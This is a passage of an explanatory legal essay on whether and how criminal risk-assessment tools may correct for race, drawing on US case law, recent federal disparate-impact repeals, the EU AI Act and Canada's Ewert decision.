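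In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about a congressional map, the U.S. Supreme Court majority said that precedent recognises only two compelling interests: avoiding imminent and serious risks to safety in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. For such a remedy, the government must define the injury precisely and have a "strong basis in evidence" that its action is necessary. A general wish to undo the effects of "societal discrimination" is not enough.

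A county that added race to its risk scores to offset unequal policing would probably have to rely on the second interest. National arrest rates, like those in the Harris County study, would not identify discrimination by the county's own police. Even a good local estimate might not be enough, because under *Washington v. Davis* (1976) a policy with racially unequal effects violates the Equal Protection Clause only if the government intended to discriminate. If commanders sent patrols wherever residents made the most emergency calls, for example, black residents might face a higher chance of arrest without any constitutional violation for the county to remedy.

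Some scholars have tried to design corrections that could pass this test. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) summarises an article by Ho and Xiang, who argue that a correction is most defensible and most likely to be fair when developers fit it closely to an institution's own history of discrimination. Meyn (2021), in *Race-Based Remedies in Criminal Law*, proposes a "racial disparity cap" for risk tools and uses Milwaukee County as a case study. Both proposals predate the 2023 ruling, which made them harder to defend legally.

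### Scoring a person and testing a tool

A developer can use race without making it an input to anyone's score. The legal risk depends on how:

| Use of race | Can two people who differ only in race get different scores? | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| As an input to the score, or to set separate corrections or cut-offs | Yes | Strict scrutiny, so very hard to defend |
| In training only, with one formula for everyone | No | Unsettled |
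| To choose between models that do not use race | No | Unsettled, but easier to defend |
| To measure the errors of a finished tool | No | Easiest to defend |

Banks, Charles and colleagues point out in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that a system can produce racial disparities, or rely on proxies for race, without anyone considering race. A decision-maker who picks a model because it reduces those disparities, however, does consider race. A colour-blind reading of the Constitution therefore threatens attempts to reduce a disparity more than it threatens the tool that produced it.

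Dobbie and Yang propose two methods that use race only in training. One trains a model with race included, then gives every defendant the same average value for race when calculating scores. The other estimates its weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. Dobbie and Yang argue that both satisfy equal protection because nobody's score depends on their own race. In data from New York City's pretrial system, both methods substantially reduced the number of black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

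The methods are less useful when policing depends on the district. In the earlier example of a city with heavier policing in the east, race gets no weight once the model includes postcode, so the first method changes nothing. A model trained only on white defendants would still score people in the east higher.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the 2023 ruling does not prevent businesses from looking for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, because the Supreme Court objected to race as a "determinative tip" for individual applicants. It adds that the Equal Protection Clause does not apply directly to private companies, but this doesn't help courts or prison services, which are public bodies.

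Acting on the results of a racial audit can be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did much better than black candidates, and the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination under employment law. A developer who compares models before using any of them is in a better position, because the developer isn't taking away a result that someone has already earned.

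*Callais* offers some support for this approach by analogy. The majority noted that computers make it easy to find an alternative map that meets all of a state's legitimate goals with greater racial balance, if one exists. But it barred plaintiffs from using race to draw such maps. A developer could similarly build several models without using race and then compare their effects by race. The analogy is loose, since *Callais* was about what plaintiffs must prove in a voting case.

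The Trump administration is suspicious even of testing a tool for racial impact. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) argues that organisations that have to analyse racial impact to avoid liability come under pressure to use race to change the results. However, the law firm Pillsbury notes that guidance from the attorney general in July 2025 had recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria. A county can cite that guidance to support auditing its tool, but acting on the results remains legally risky.

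### Place as a substitute for race

American courts usually require only that a distinction between places be rational, a much easier test to pass than strict scrutiny. A tool could, for example, give less weight to drug arrests from heavily searched districts, whatever the person's race. This would also correct for policing more accurately than a discount based on race. Suppose 70% of a county's black defendants and 20% of its white defendants live in heavily policed districts. A discount for all black defendants would include the 30% who live elsewhere and miss the 20% of white defendants who live in those districts.

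A correction based on place becomes legally risky if its purpose is racial. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, which examines university admissions after the 2023 ruling, finds that current doctrine is inconsistent on whether a government may deliberately use neutral criteria to achieve racial diversity. In cases on explicit racial classifications, courts tell governments to try neutral means first, which implies that neutral means are lawful. But courts can apply strict scrutiny to a neutral policy if officials adopted it for a racial purpose.

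Neutral criteria can also hide discrimination. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a lending algorithm that ignores race but denies loans to people who attended a particular high school. A county would therefore be best able to defend its correction if it chose districts by measured search rates and justified the correction as making predictions of reoffending more accurate. A list of districts chosen for their racial makeup would be much harder to defend.

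### Does equal treatment require a correction?

The disagreement over race-aware corrections is partly about whom to compare. Supporters compare people with the same conduct. If one has a longer record only because police searched more often, a race-blind tool already treats them unequally. The government is partly responsible for that inequality because public officials decided where to search. Supporters can also cite Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, who argue that fairness adjustments need not endanger the public.

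Opponents object that a racial correction would give different scores to defendants of different races who have the same file, making a defendant's liberty depend on how police treated other people of the same race. The correction can also harm the group its supporters want to protect. Black offenders appear less likely than white offenders to be arrested for robbery, so a correction for that offence would raise black defendants' scores relative to white defendants' scores. A legal rule that allowed racial corrections for drug offences would be hard to limit to cases where they lowered black defendants' scores.

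Race-blind scoring can give different scores to people who behaved the same way, as supporters of racial correction point out, but this is a better reason to measure policing than to use race as a substitute for it. Race is a poor guide to how heavily police have searched a particular person, and the size of any racial correction depends on chances of arrest that researchers can only estimate roughly.

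### Sex as an input in State v. Loomis

American courts have been more willing to accept sex as an input. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the assessment as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because COMPAS took sex into account, but the state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016 (FindLaw, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*).

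The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, because its formula was secret. Loomis believed that sex was a risk factor, while the state said that COMPAS compared each person with a reference group of the same sex. The court thought a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, since men have higher recidivism rates on average. It concluded that including sex made the tool more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in choosing the sentence.

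The decision offers little support for using race. Loomis did not bring an equal-protection claim, and courts review classifications by race more strictly than those by sex. Statistics may not be enough to justify even a classification by sex. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which Loomis cited, the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher minimum age for men than for women to buy weak beer, despite the state's statistical evidence.

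The accuracy argument could also make the distortion from policing worse. If accuracy is measured against arrest records, the reasoning in *Loomis* supports using any input that helps predict arrest, including one that reproduces unequal policing.

The Wisconsin court barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that no validation study has been done in Wisconsin, that there are concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders, and that it needs continued monitoring and updating. The court did not require a warning that heavier policing can raise a score.

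### Federal disparate-impact policy in late 2026

Disparate-impact liability applies to a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without enough justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Justice Department regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 imposed this liability on police, courts and prisons that received federal money. The department repealed those provisions on December 10, 2025, following an executive order that April. Title VI still bans recipients of federal money from discriminating intentionally, but the department will no longer use it to pursue them for unintended effects.

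Other departments have followed. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) repealed its own provisions in June. The Education Department did so in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the Department of Health and Human Services issued a similar rule on July 24, according to LeadingAge, an association of service providers for older people. A federal judge permanently barred the Justice Department and the Environmental Protection Agency from enforcing certain Title VI disparate-impact requirements against Louisiana entities, according to Dickerson's *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (2026).

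Individual defendants could not sue under these regulations even before the repeal, because the Supreme Court had ruled out private lawsuits under them in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). But a federal agency could have used the regulations to investigate a county's risk tool, and the repeal removes that possibility. A later administration could restore the regulations, but Banks and colleagues see a longer-lasting threat in the Supreme Court's view of equal protection, which could invalidate laws that require or even permit a response to racial disparities.

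### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use only profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit an offence. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

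A system that predicted offending from age, family and postcode alone would probably be illegal under the Act. A tool that assesses a convicted person partly on the facts of their offences is more likely to fall outside the ban, but the Act classes tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk when they are used by law-enforcement authorities, including those that carry out criminal sentences. The Act does not bind the United Kingdom, and it applies only to AI systems. Developers could dispute whether a fixed table of points is an AI system.

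Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, including where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. They must also formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. This second duty is closely related to label bias, because a developer who uses rearrest to represent reoffending is making an assumption about the chance of arrest. But Ceccon and colleagues note that the rules do not define how developers should detect and reduce bias in practice.

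The Act also makes an exception to Europe's strict limits on processing data about racial or ethnic origin. Developers of high-risk systems may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must control access, may not pass the data to others, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The exception gives developers a legal basis for testing and design, but not for using ethnicity to score an individual.

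These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027 for reoffending tools. Whether a developer must comply in late 2026 therefore depends on the amended timetable as well as the 2024 text.

General discrimination law also applies. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) explains that European law on indirect discrimination allows a practice that pursues a legitimate aim through appropriate means, and questions whether predictions trained on a biased "ground truth" are appropriate. For reoffending tools, public safety is a legitimate aim, but a rearrest score may not be an appropriate means if the chance of arrest differs greatly between groups.

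### Ewert v. Canada

Canada's Supreme Court treated the problem as one of accuracy in prison records. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

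In 2018 the majority ruled that the prison service had broken a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The service had known of concerns about the tools for years but had not done the research to resolve them. To keep using the tools, it had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for that group.

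Ewert lost his constitutional claims, including his discrimination claim, because he did not prove that the tools overestimated the risk for Indigenous prisoners. The statutory duty was more useful to him because it made the prison service responsible for checking its own tools. But the service could satisfy this duty with a validation study that compares scores with later convictions, and such a study would not reveal any distortion from heavier policing of Indigenous people.

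### Data, validation and challenges in court

Police hold most of the data needed for a correction, such as patrol logs and records of stops and searches. None of the laws described above requires them to give these records to risk tool developers. A police force may also be reluctant to supply evidence that could expose it to criticism or lawsuits. A court could make access to the data a condition of adopting a tool, but the court would need an agreement with the police, and probably outside researchers to estimate how many offences go undetected.

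Few laws give developers a reason to check how policing affects their predictions. Dobbie and Yang list state laws on risk assessment at sentencing, and several use the word "validated". Ohio, for example, requires its corrections department to select a "single validated risk assessment tool". The passages they quote do not specify which outcome a tool must predict, so a validation study based on rearrest could meet the requirement. Neither the AI Act nor *Ewert* requires validation against self-reported offending or any other measure that does not depend on the police.

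A defendant who challenges a score has a similar problem. Loomis's COMPAS report recorded 12 previous arrests, and the Wisconsin court held that he had a fair opportunity to check such answers. He could dispute the number, but that would not show how much offending the arrests represented or how many he would have had in a less heavily policed neighbourhood.

An equal-protection challenge is harder still. *Beyond Intent*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that unintended harm does not violate the Equal Protection Clause, and that many equal-protection claims in criminal justice fail because a discriminatory purpose is hard to prove. Statistics about a group rarely prove one. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge based on a study of racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences, because the study did not prove that anyone had acted with a discriminatory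 purpose in McCleskey's own case.

A defence lawyer will usually have a better chance of persuading the judge to give the score less weight. The lawyer could explain that the tool predicts arrest, identify which earlier arrests came from street searches and, if the formula is public, show what the score would be without them. This argument requires neither proof of discrimination nor a racial adjustment to the score, but it depends on the judge's discretion and on the lawyer having the time and police records to make it.
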